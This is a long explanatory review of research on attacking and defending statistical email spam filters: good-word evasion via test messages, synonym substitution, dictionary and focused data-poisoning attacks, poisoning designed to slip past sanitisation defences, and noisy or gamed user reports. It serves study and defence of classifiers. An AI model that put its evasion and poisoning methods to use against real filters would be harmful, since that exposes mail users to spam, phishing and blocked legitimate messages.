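The number of test messages grows only moderately with the number of words involved. The spammer can beat the filter without knowing whether a given word can ever affect its decision. Finding that out in the same setting is an NP-complete problem, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

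### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

Maxent caught more spam than naive Bayes, but spammers who could send test messages needed only about a third as many words to get spam past it, because its weights were more spread out. Its average good word was slightly weaker than that of naive Bayes, but its strongest had a weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for the strongest in naive Bayes. Adding that one word moved the median spam message's score 63% of the way to passing as legitimate.

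Without test messages, a spammer has little chance of picking out these few powerful words, and naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat overall. Sending test messages lets the spammer find the words. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness, because legitimate senders don't search for the filter's strongest words, and the spammers whose old mail is used in the tests weren't reacting to the filter.

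Lowd and Meek also trained a maxent filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to help further but make the filter less accurate on mail that nobody had tampered with.

### Retraining on the disguised mail

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. To test it, they disguised spam by adding random words from a list of 1,000 good words until each message got through, giving up after 100 words. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the First-N attack and 87% less when they came from Best-N. Maxent blocked over 99% less under either attack.

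They then added disguised messages, labelled as spam, to the training data and copied them several times to give them extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the disguised spam as they had of the original. Maxent, which had been almost useless under attack, did as well as naive Bayes.

The filters recovered impressively, but the test favored them. The spammer kept using the same 1,000 words after the filter had learned them. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, which slightly inflates the filters' performance. Their case for retraining depends on the filter learning new words before spammers switch to others, which they hoped was true but did not test. If First-N can find a new list with a few thousand test messages, the spammer may need only hours, while the filter has to wait for users to report the new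 spam.

Retraining can also make a filter count ordinary words as evidence of spam, even when they appear in legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu had already called for tests of how retraining affects false positives.

### Random answers

The search procedures rely on consistent answers from the filter, but Lowd and Meek expected that making some decisions at random would not stop them. If the filter is wrong 10% of the time, a spammer who sends each test message three times and takes the majority result will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. With five copies, the error rate falls below 1%. Making errors more common near the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because the spammer can then infer from inconsistent answers that the threshold is close. Random errors would also make the filter misclassify users' real mail.

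Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants edited spam and phishing messages (messages that trick people into revealing private information). They had 20 tries per task to get a message past a naive Bayes filter while changing it as little as possible, and earned more for better results. In some tasks, the filter reversed 10% of its answers at random.

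Randomly reversing some of the filter's answers lowered the participants' average score from 26.87 to 20.29, on a scale from 10 to 100. The filter blocked 77% of tries without reversals and 82% with them. That five-point rise probably understates the effect on the participants. Most tries were bad enough to block, so the reversals let through more messages than they stopped. If the 82% includes the reversed answers, the filter must have rejected about 90% of those tries before any reversals.

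The result is consistent with Lowd and Meek, whose attacker is a program that can send thousands of test messages. People with only 20 tries can't repeat each one, and these participants were not told whether the answers were noisy. Random answers may slow down a person who edits spam by hand but do much less against an automated search. A 10% error rate would also be unacceptable in a real filter, since it would send one in ten legitimate messages to the spam folder.

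The experiment also revealed a more practical defence. Participants had more trouble disguising messages when the filter counted a larger share of the words. Engineers often reduce the number of words a filter uses, to make it faster or to stop it from learning chance patterns in the training data. Ke and colleagues warned that cutting too many words makes the filter easier to evade.

### Filters that expect a disguise

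A filter could try to predict disguised spam instead of waiting for it to arrive. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter both gain and lose points. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added. The spammer finds the smallest set of words that will get the message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and adds them if there are fewer than 20. The filter gains a point for each correct decision, loses a point for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocks.

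The filter's best reply is to work out what each message may have looked like before the spammer changed it. If A(x) is the message into which the spammer would turn x, the probability that spam arrives in the form x′ is:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

Suppose adding "syntax" is the easiest way to get "cheap pills" past the ordinary filter. The new filter is built on the assumption that spammers will turn "cheap pills" into "cheap pills syntax", so it adds the probability of the original message to that of the disguised one.

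Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, with a penalty of 10 points for blocking a legitimate message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised and all 481 after the spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 of the messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

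These results depend on the spammer knowing the ordinary filter's exact weights and always finding the easiest disguise, and on the new filter being built with that knowledge. Under its formula, the new filter classifies a spam message as legitimate if it would have been easy to disguise but arrives undisguised, because a spammer would have disguised it. A spammer who knew about the new filter could therefore send the original message. Lowd and Meek objected that the attacker in this model knows everything about the filter but nothing about its adjustments.

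Dalvi and colleagues also let simulated spammers and the filter respond to each other over many rounds. Spammers added the best good words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and spammers dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the filter learned to treat them as good again, and spammers went back to them. The filter's average score kept alternating between two values. Real spammers might behave differently, because the simulated ones had a fixed way of modelling the filter, but the cycle shows how retraining can make an old trick work again.

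*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a filter designed to keep good words from cancelling out bad ones. The filter divides a message into parts and treats the whole message as spam if any part looks like spam. The most successful version, called split-term, puts spam-like words in one part, neutral words in another, and words typical of legitimate mail in a third. Any good words a spammer adds go into the third part and leave the spam-like part unchanged.

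The researchers trained filters on ordinary mail from the 2006 TREC collection, then added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in later mail. The table gives the share of spam each filter caught when its threshold was set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
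| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

The 50% for naive Bayes is about what a filter would score if it missed every disguised message and caught all the others. The attack reduced split-term's score very little, though split-term caught slightly less spam than the other two when nobody was attacking. Ignoring good words would have let much more spam through. A logistic regression filter that used only spam-like words was immune to the attack but never caught more than 72.3% of the spam, because filters need good words to recognise legitimate mail that contains some spam-like words.

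How the filter divides messages also matters. Cutting each message in half worked fairly well when the spammer put all the good words at the end, but when the spammer scattered them through the text, the filter caught 50.6% of spam instead of 67.3%. In an extreme test, Jorgensen and colleagues gave the spammer the filter's training mail and its list of words. Split-term did best, but they considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

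### Replacing the suspicious words

Split-term protects only against added words. A spammer can also remove suspicious words, which Graham considered the more promising strategy. But in 2003 Graham thought this would be too much work for most spammers, because software could insert random words, while rewriting a sales pitch in less suspicious language "would take AI".

A few years later, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated a crude version in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. Their program looked up each word's spam probability in a copy of SpamAssassin they had trained themselves, then used a thesaurus to replace high-probability words with lower-probability synonyms. They could use their own filter in place of the victim's because spam changes slowly. On average, about 80 of the 100 most common words in one month's spam were also among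 the top 100 in another month of the same year.

The program's substitutions were sometimes clumsy. It changed "lose weight" to "drop off weight" and suggested "locomote" for "go". It had no synonym for brand names such as "Viagra". Still, it raised the number of spam messages that got past Zdziarski's filter DSPAM from 25 out of 100 to 56. The number rose from 15 to 23 against Gmail and from 25 to 32 against SpamAssassin.

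SpamAssassin held up better because it used word probabilities as only one of several tests. It also checked the links in a message against lists of web addresses known from earlier spam. It marked a message as spam at a total of 5 points, and some links scored more than 10 on their own. The spammer would have had to change the web address as well as the words to get those messages through.

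## Could spammers corrupt a filter through the mail it learned from?

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found against good-word attacks, and it depends on users reporting the disguised spam. A spammer can also use those reports to poison the filter, by sending junk mail full of ordinary words that the filter then learns to associate with spam.

A user who reports such a message as spam has labelled it correctly. The label still harms the filter, because the filter treats every word in a spam message as evidence of spam, and the attacker chose the words. Checking whether users label their mail honestly and accurately therefore does not stop the attack.

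Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on SpamBayes. They assumed that the attacker could send mail that the victim's filter would later train on, which they called the contamination assumption. They also restricted the attacker in two ways. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and the filter always learned the attack mail as spam.

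### Why the attacker adds every word

The attacker chooses the words in the attack mail to give the victim's next legitimate message as high a spam score as possible. Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's spam score without changing the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The ideal attack message therefore contains every word that might appear in the victim's legitimate mail.

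An attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate this by sending a whole dictionary, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack. Unlike in a good-word attack, the spammer doesn't have to find out which words the filter treats as innocent, because the dictionary includes them.

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages and then receives 101 dictionary messages. Before smoothing, a word's score is the share of spam that contains it divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it.

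A word that has appeared in 20 ham messages and 1 spam message starts with a score of about .05. After the attack, it has appeared in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.0%, against 0.4% of ham, so its score rises to 2.0/2.4, or about .83. A word that has appeared in 1,000 ham messages and 50 spam messages also starts at about .05, but after the attack it has appeared in 3.0% of spam and 20% of ham, so its score rises only to .13.

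The attack therefore does the most damage to rare words. Many of these words are the ones that best identify one person's legitimate mail, as "Lisp" did for Graham.

Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from the public TREC 2005 collection. A simulated attacker who could include every possible word soon made the filter label all ham as spam. The researchers also tried two real word lists, a spell-checker's dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. The Usenet list did more harm because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages built from that list, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. Nelson and colleagues judged that such a filter would be useless to most users.

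The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original set of 10,000 messages, which made each attack message about 300 times as long as an ordinary one. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list, the anti-spam developer Justin Mason wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000 words, the attacker would need about 90 times as many messages to cover the Usenet list equally well.

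In a later experiment, reported in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) gave each attack message the length of a real spam message and filled it with words drawn at random according to their frequency in ham. The filter learned from 7,977 real spam messages, and its accuracy dropped rapidly only once the attack exceeded about 20,000 messages. Accuracy fell faster under a stronger version of the attack, which used only words more common in ham than in spam. The filter was not SpamBayes, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker who has to send normal-sized messages needs far more than 1% of the training mail.

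### Blocking one particular message

In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block a particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker sends mail containing as many of that message's words as they can guess. Names work especially well if they are new to the filter. With Robinson's smoothing, the score of a company name that has never appeared in the victim's mail would rise from .5 to above .99 after 101 attack messages.

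Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The words the attacker failed to guess became slightly less spam-like, because the attack messages added spam that didn't contain them, but the effect was too small to protect most of the targets.

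These percentages are rough because there were so few targets. A focused attack is more practical than a dictionary attack in that its messages can be short. It also has little effect on other mail, so the victim has less reason to suspect the filter.

### Rejecting mail that makes the filter worse

If a message would damage the filter, the operator may be able to detect this before training on it. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message as follows:

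1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail, and 50 others to use as a test.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws and take the average.
5. Discard the new message if it makes the filter much worse.

The small training set matters because a single message would barely change a filter trained on thousands.

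They tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

This was a perfect score in a small test. Only about 25 of the 50 test messages were ham, so even ordinary spam could make the filter misjudge four of them. The test used just 120 ordinary messages, so it gives little evidence of how often RONI would reject useful spam examples from a real mail stream.

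RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. It measures damage to the classification of mail the operator already has, whereas a focused attack damages the classification of a message that hasn't arrived yet. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a variant that measures only the effect on the target. But the operator would have to know the target first, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try to keep each message's effect below the cutoff.

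RONI also needs trustworthy mail to test against. Miller and colleagues note that it assumes the filter was first trained on clean data and attacked later. If the original training set already contains attack mail, the operator would have to consider an enormous number of ways to divide the set into clean and poisoned messages.

Their alternative looks at the spam collection as a whole. It fits two word distributions to the mail labelled as spam, one meant to describe real spam and the other attack mail that resembles ham. It then discards the distribution whose messages look mostly like ham. When the attack arrived during retraining, this kept accuracy at around 90% no matter how many attack messages they sent, up to 100,000. However, all the attack mail in this test followed one simple pattern, which made it easier to separate from real spam.

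In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past defences that remove unusual training examples. One such defence discards any example far from its nearest neighbours, so they placed several poisoned examples close together, which made each one look normal. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate on Enron mail from 3% to 24%, despite the defences. Older attacks that were not designed to evade these defences had failed against them.

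Koh and colleagues did not test RONI, and their attacker had more knowledge and control than most spammers would have. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test messages and the training procedure, and could choose both the content and the labels of the poisoned examples. But the results are a reason to distrust a defence tested only against attacks that weren't designed to get past it, as RONI was.

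### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's thresholds while leaving the attack mail in the training set. A dictionary attack tends to raise the scores of both spam and ham. If most spam still scores higher than most ham, new thresholds might separate them again.

Instead of using SpamBayes's two fixed thresholds, the new version trains on half of the mail, scores the other half and sets the thresholds from those scores. For each possible threshold t, it computes:

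g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

Both quantities in the denominator count errors that a filter with a single threshold at t would make. One version of the defence sets the lower threshold where g is .05, so only one in twenty of these errors is spam that scored too low. It sets the upper threshold where g is .95, so only one in twenty is ham that scored too high.

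With these thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam at any strength of attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the mail. Users would no longer lose legitimate messages to the spam folder, but they would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, so a spammer who launched the attack to make people look at spam again would have succeeded.

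### Did spammers do this in practice?

By 2006, anti-spam companies were making opposite claims about poisoning. Graham-Cumming observed in a Virus Bulletin review that Process Software and Graham, who had Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning didn't work, while Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it did. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, because he wrote POPFile.

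Much of the published evidence he reviewed concerned good words that help spam get through. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) ran the main test of poisoning that blocks legitimate mail, reported in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*. They added about 100 common English words to each spam message in a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. Precision, the share of blocked messages that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. These figures imply that the filter blocked about 10% of legitimate mail instead of 4%. The precision of a filter that used only the most informative words fell less, from 94.5% to 84.5%.

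Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would do this. The poisoned filter caught all the spam, including the few messages it had missed before, so the spammers who added the words got less of their mail delivered. The researchers compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, because the attack would need all the most active spammers to cooperate, but each would do better by leaving the words out while the others added them. Filters that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also take a long time to corrupt.

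One attacker can carry out a dictionary attack without this cooperation by sending mail whose only purpose is to damage the filter. But that attacker has to pay for a large mailing that sells nothing, and if the victim turns the filter off, every other spammer benefits without sharing the expense.

In his own experiment, Graham-Cumming tried to weaken the evidence from spam-like words. A word's spam score depends partly on the share of spam messages that contain it, so he flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter retrained on its own classifications, so no user had to label anything. As the spam collection grew, words like "Viagra" appeared in a smaller share of it and their scores fell. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, or more than 3,000 for each success. The operator could stop the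 attack by deleting rarely seen words from the filter's records.

He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but Nelson and colleagues published their focused attack two years later.

Five months after the review, a much easier attack on Graham-Cumming's own filter, POPFile, appeared in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006). It exploited POPFile's practice of counting every repetition of a word. They took a spam message that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In that user's mail, "one" was only slightly more typical of ham than of spam, with a weight of about −0.14. But 1,000 copies added −143 to the original message's total of +8.7, so POPFile let it through. They estimated that a randomly chosen common word would work 50% to 80% of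 the time.

The user's correction then made the filter worse. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three more spam messages, which repeated "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times each. POPFile let all three through, and the researchers relabelled them as spam, as a user should. POPFile then classified a short, friendly note containing the three words as spam, with a probability of 99.98%. It had previously given the note a probability of almost 100% of being legitimate.

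They had picked the words to match that note, although all three are common enough for a spammer to hit on by chance. The attack also depended on how POPFile counts words. SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a word, so repeating the word within a message gains nothing, and POPFile could get similar protection by capping the count. "Defeatable" was right here, but only once someone had found the flaw.

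In his 2008 post, Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 study, reported that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. This is fairly good evidence that spammers were not using dictionary attacks, because messages with tens of thousands of unrelated words are conspicuous. It is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because their mail can look like ordinary junk and a victim may never learn that a legitimate message went missing.

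Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz showed in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* how little mail a focused attack might need. They wanted to stop people from receiving emails from Helios, an online voting system that emails voters their login details. Helios uses standard templates, so an attacker can guess most of the wording. They wrote 50 attack messages of 115 words each, alternating words from the templates with typical spam words. They then trained Bogofilter, which had blocked almost no legitimate mail in the TREC tests, on the messages one at a time.

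Bogofilter scored 12 genuine Helios emails from four made-up elections after each attack message. Their spam scores rose sharply after a few attack messages. The attack took more messages when Bogofilter had learned from more ordinary mail. But even when Bogofilter had trained on the full Enron collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were enough in some cases to push a genuine email above the 99% threshold for spam. Bogofilter can retrain on its own classifications, so the attack might work without any action by the user.

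Jonker and colleagues assumed in their experiment that voters would mark every attack message as spam. To change an election, the attacker would also have to know whom to target, and those voters would have to overlook the missing email. The researchers suggested that election officials could send a text message when they email the login details, or that voters could set their filters to always accept mail from the election address. The researchers did not test the attack on Gmail because doing so might teach its shared filter to block emails from real elections.

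An attacker has more to gain from getting a filter to learn spam as legitimate mail. This can help a spammer's own advertisements reach the inbox, whereas dictionary and focused attacks only block other people's mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009), in *Misleading learners*, added an attack on SpamBayes that gets spam delivered to the inbox. The clearest evidence of poisoning in practice also involves mislabeled mail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam".

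## How reliable were users' labels when nobody was cheating?

The spammers who reported spam to Gmail as "not spam" were lying, but honest users also mislabel mail, for three different reasons. Some press the wrong button or read too quickly, some disagree with other users about whether a message is welcome, and some believe a message that was written to deceive them. The filter gets the same kind of label in all three cases, but a remedy that works for careless clicks may do nothing about deception.

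### A public vote on 92,189 messages

Graham-Cumming's *SpamOrHam* (2006) describes a website of the same name where anyone could label random messages from the public TREC 2005 email collection. For each message, visitors clicked "This is Spam", "This is Ham" or "I'm not sure".

Visitors cast more than 207,000 votes and judged 81,013 of the 92,189 messages. Graham-Cumming reported that they agreed with the TREC organisers' reference labels on 91.7% of the judged messages, though his counts give 92.0%. On 1,894 messages a single voter contradicted the reference label, on 2,992 the votes were tied, and on 1,618 several people voted and their overall verdict contradicted the label. The last group makes up 2% of the judged messages, which may be why he estimated that people get up to 2% of messages wrong.

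Some of these contradictions were the organisers' mistakes. For example, voters correctly marked a message to an alumni mailing list as legitimate when the reference label was spam. But several voters marked electronic greeting cards and a genuine US Airways marketing email as spam, and many mistook a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one. The voters were judging strangers' mail, so they couldn't know whether the recipient had asked for the airline's offers.

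A single vote was less reliable than you would expect from the 2%. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) took 80,476 of the messages that had at least two votes and drew two votes at random for each, making two sets of votes. Each set differed from the reference labels on 6.9% of messages. In the first set, voters labeled 10.5% of legitimate mail as spam and 4.2% of spam as legitimate.

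The best filters made far fewer errors than this. On the same collection, a logistic regression filter that learned from the reference labels was wrong less than 0.5% of the time. Ordinary people's votes are therefore a poor way to compare good filters. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can appear to be wrong anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5% of the time, depending on how often it and the voters make the same mistakes.

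### Which errors average out

Statisticians distinguish random error, which varies unpredictably from one label to the next, from systematic error, which follows a pattern. Suppose each person has a 7% chance of mislabelling a message, independently of everyone else. The majority of three people will be wrong 1.4% of the time, and the majority of eleven only about once in 25,000 messages. Now suppose a forged bank notice convinces 60% of the people who read it. Collecting more votes then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, with the chance rising from 75% for eleven readers to about 98% for 101.

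A filter may get only one label per message, but it similarly averages labels across messages that share words. If a word appears in 200 spam messages and no legitimate ones, and users mislabel 5% of those messages at random, the filter counts the word in 190 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones. If the collections of spam and legitimate mail are equally large, the word's spam score is .95, which is still strong evidence of spam. If the word instead comes from a forgery that 60% of users believe, the counts are 80 and 120, and the score falls to .40, which the filter treats as weak evidence of legitimate mail.

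In SpamOrHam, disagreements with the reference label were concentrated on certain messages. Both votes contradicted the label on 1,467 messages, compared with about 460 expected if the two votes on each message had gone wrong independently at the rates above. Some of these messages were probably easy to misjudge, while others had a wrong reference label or were ones where voters defined spam differently. *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* also found that labelling errors can depend substantially on a message's content.

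In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh used a commercial filter in place of a human labeller. They trained new filters using only its verdicts on 123,100 messages as labels. The commercial filter looked for near-copies of spam that people had already reported, so its mistakes had little to do with the words in a message. It missed 6.64% of the spam, but a naive Bayes filter trained on its verdicts missed only 0.29% while blocking the same share of legitimate mail.

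A logistic regression filter trained on the same verdicts missed 5.98%, because it learned to reproduce the commercial filter's mistakes. Whether errors average out therefore depends partly on the learning method. It also depends on where the labels come from. Cormack and Mojdeh trained filters on SpamAssassin's verdicts for another person's mail. SpamAssassin relies partly on patterns in the text, which a learning filter can pick up along with the errors they cause. This time naive Bayes missed 18.9% of the spam, more than SpamAssassin's 16.7%.

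### Filters trained on fallible votes

The main TREC tests simulated a user who never mislabels anything. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, dropped this assumption and found that wrong labels could harm or even break the best filters, including recent TREC winners. They tried several modifications, which worked against errors spread uniformly at random but much less well against the errors real people make.

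Cormack and Kołcz later trained 17 filters on the SpamOrHam votes, using one vote per message. They measured errors against the organisers' reference labels and against "fused" labels, made by combining the filters' own results. The table gives the error rates of six of these filters, with each filter's threshold set so that it misclassified the same share of spam as of legitimate mail.

| Filter | Against reference labels | Against fused labels |
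|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.99% | 5.37% |
| Support vector machine, retuned | 1.82% | 0.85% |
| Logistic regression | 4.27% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression, slower learning | 2.13% | 1.26% |
| Naive Bayes | 4.62% | 3.60% |
| Bogofilter | 2.88% | 2.01% |

A support vector machine, like logistic regression, gives each feature a weight. Training sets these weights using a penalty for messages they don't fit. A high penalty makes the weights fit nearly every label, which works well only if the labels are right. Lowering the penalty turned the worst filter in the test into the best. The logistic regression filter adjusts its weights a little after each label, and making these adjustments ten times smaller cut its errors by half or more.

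Another modification was to train eight copies of a filter on separate eighths of the mail and combine them. This helped logistic regression about as much as slower learning did, but made naive Bayes slightly worse. The better filters disagreed with the reference labels much less often than the voters who had trained them did.

The two papers reach different conclusions about whether real people's errors are harder to learn from than random ones, although Cormack co-wrote both. Cormack and Kołcz argued that filters handle both kinds about equally well, and that mistakes in the labels used for scoring had made the retuned support vector machine look mediocre in the earlier study. Their evidence comes from the fused labels, but the filters had all learned from the same votes. They may therefore have picked up the same mistakes, which the fused labels would count as correct. Cormack and Kołcz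 acknowledged this risk of "group think". Their result is good evidence that filters can overcome scattered errors, but much weaker evidence about errors that most voters share.

### Gray mail and the spam button

Some mail has no single correct label. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) studied messages that one person could reasonably call spam and another legitimate, such as newsletters and advertisements from real companies. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited offers from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider such offers spam.

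*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) measured how common this disagreement was at Hotmail, which asked more than 200,000 volunteers a day to label messages. Unlike the SpamOrHam voters, these volunteers labelled their own mail. Of 2.67 million messages from April and May 2007, 848,153 belonged to mailings with at least five near-identical copies in the sample. About a quarter of those messages were in mailings that between 20% and 80% of labellers called spam. These mailings made up 8.1% of the full sample, and mailings with any disagreement made up 21.2%.

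A filter that treats every copy of a message alike must get some of this mail wrong. It makes the fewest errors by using the majority label for each mailing. Chang and colleagues calculated that such a filter would still misclassify 1.54% of all mail, but this figure is too low. At least a fifth of the labels in each heavily disputed mailing go against the majority, and those labels alone amount to about 43,000 errors, or 1.6% of all mail. The total of 41,068 errors that Chang and colleagues reported equals the number of mailings they found, so they may have counted mailings instead of messages.

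They also tried treating the disagreement as carelessness, by giving every copy in a mailing the majority's label. Correcting the training labels this way barely improved the filter. Correcting the test labels made its score much better, but only because the minority's complaints no longer counted as errors, and it would not have changed what reached the recipients' inboxes.

What helped was a simple model of each user. It estimates the share of a user's mail that is spam:

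estimated share = (s + βP) / (n + β)

Here n is the number of messages the user has received in the past, s is how many of them were spam, P is the share of spam in everyone's mail, and β is the weight given to P as a starting guess. The rule has the same form as Robinson's smoothing for words. Chang and colleagues set β to 1 and combined the estimate with an ordinary filter's verdict on the content, which in effect gives each user a separate threshold. If half of all mail is spam and a message's content gives no clue either way, the model gives the message an 80% chance of being spam for a user who labels 80% of their mail as spam, and a 20% chance for one who labels 20% that way.

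They tested this on 1.9 million messages from senders whose past mail had received mixed labels. With thresholds set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the ordinary filter caught 38.2% of the spam and the personalised one caught 60.8%. Some of this gain comes from differences in how much unmistakable spam users receive, rather than differences in taste, because the model also raises its spam estimates for users who receive more of it. A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for a whole inbox, but these messages were unusually hard to classify.

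Most users don't label all their mail. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues note in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009) that the majority provide very little data. Chang and colleagues therefore also simulated users who only pressed the spam button. When these users reported a fifth of the spam that reached their inboxes, the filter caught 43% of spam, up from 37%.

The spam button is an ambiguous signal. Yih and colleagues note that people who tire of a newsletter they signed up for commonly report it as spam instead of unsubscribing. Graham-Cumming blamed spammers for making this worse. Some put fake unsubscribe links in their messages, and anyone who clicked one confirmed that the address was in use and got more spam, so it was sensible to press the spam button instead. But if many people use the button to get rid of US Airways offers, a shared filter may start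 blocking the offers for customers who want them.

In 2012, Hotmail estimated that gray mail caused 75% of all spam complaints, according to Isacenkova and Balzarotti's *Shades of Gray*.

### When the message fools the reader

People who disagree about an airline's offers may all be right about what they want. But the voters who called the fake PayPal message legitimate were wrong by their own standards, because nobody wants to give a password to a thief.

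Users were also the sender's target. A spammer who writes "V1agra" is trying to get past the filter and expects the reader to understand the word, whereas a phisher has to convince the reader. Graham-Cumming warned that users who retrieve phishing messages from quarantine may cause the filter to let more of them through.

Graham-Cumming did not report what share of voters the message fooled. The voters had less reason to be careful than a real customer because they had no money at stake, and they couldn't check the message against their own dealings with PayPal. But real recipients often decide quickly too. Isacenkova and Balzarotti cite research in which 70% of users often judged messages only by the sender field and subject line, which are easy to fake. They also cite a 2010 survey in which more than half of the people who had opened spam admitted doing so on purpose, because they weren't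 sure whether it was spam.

Remedies for other labelling errors work poorly against forged messages. If a forgery fools most readers, extra votes will confirm the mistake, and a filter designed to discard labels that disagree with the majority may discard those from the few people who spotted the fraud. A model of personal preferences may record a victim's trust in the forgery as a preference.

Even measuring the damage is difficult. Cormack and Kołcz defined a message's true class as the majority opinion of an imagined, infinitely large population of SpamOrHam voters, regardless of the voters' competence. This definition is reasonable for a newsletter, but under it, blocking a forgery that fools most people counts as an error. To recognise the forgery as fraud, the filter's operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reader's impression, such as which server sent the message or where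 its link leads.

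## How did reporting systems decide whom to believe, and how were they gamed?

If a filter serves only one person, a false report harms nobody else. A shared filter uses each person's reports to sort other people's mail, so a few prompt reports can protect millions of users from a new spam campaign, and enough false ones can make the filter missort mail for everyone. Attenberg and colleagues point out that anyone can join a service such as Yahoo! Mail or Gmail, including spammers who open accounts only to give false feedback. Public leaderboards that rank AI chatbots by visitors' votes are open to false votes in the same way.

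Some operators responded by giving more weight to people whose past reports had been reliable. Microsoft also chose which users to ask and which messages to ask them about.

### Fingerprints and first reporters

In 1998 the programmer Vipul Ved Prakash released Vipul's Razor, an early system for collaborative reporting. A spammer sends nearly the same message to huge numbers of people, so Prakash wanted the first few recipients to warn the rest. Prakash and Adam O'Donnell, a colleague at the anti-spam company Cloudmark, describe the later commercial version in the ACM Queue article *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems*.

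When a user reports a message, software on the user's computer reduces it to a few fingerprints, which are numbers 14 to 20 bytes long. It sends only the fingerprints, which keeps the text private and saves bandwidth. A nomination server collects the reports. The system copies any fingerprint it accepts as spam to a catalogue, and other users' software checks each new message against that catalogue.

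Another system of the time, the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, counted how many copies of a message were in circulation. A count can't distinguish spam from a popular newsletter, so other tools had to make that decision, whereas Razor's users made it themselves.

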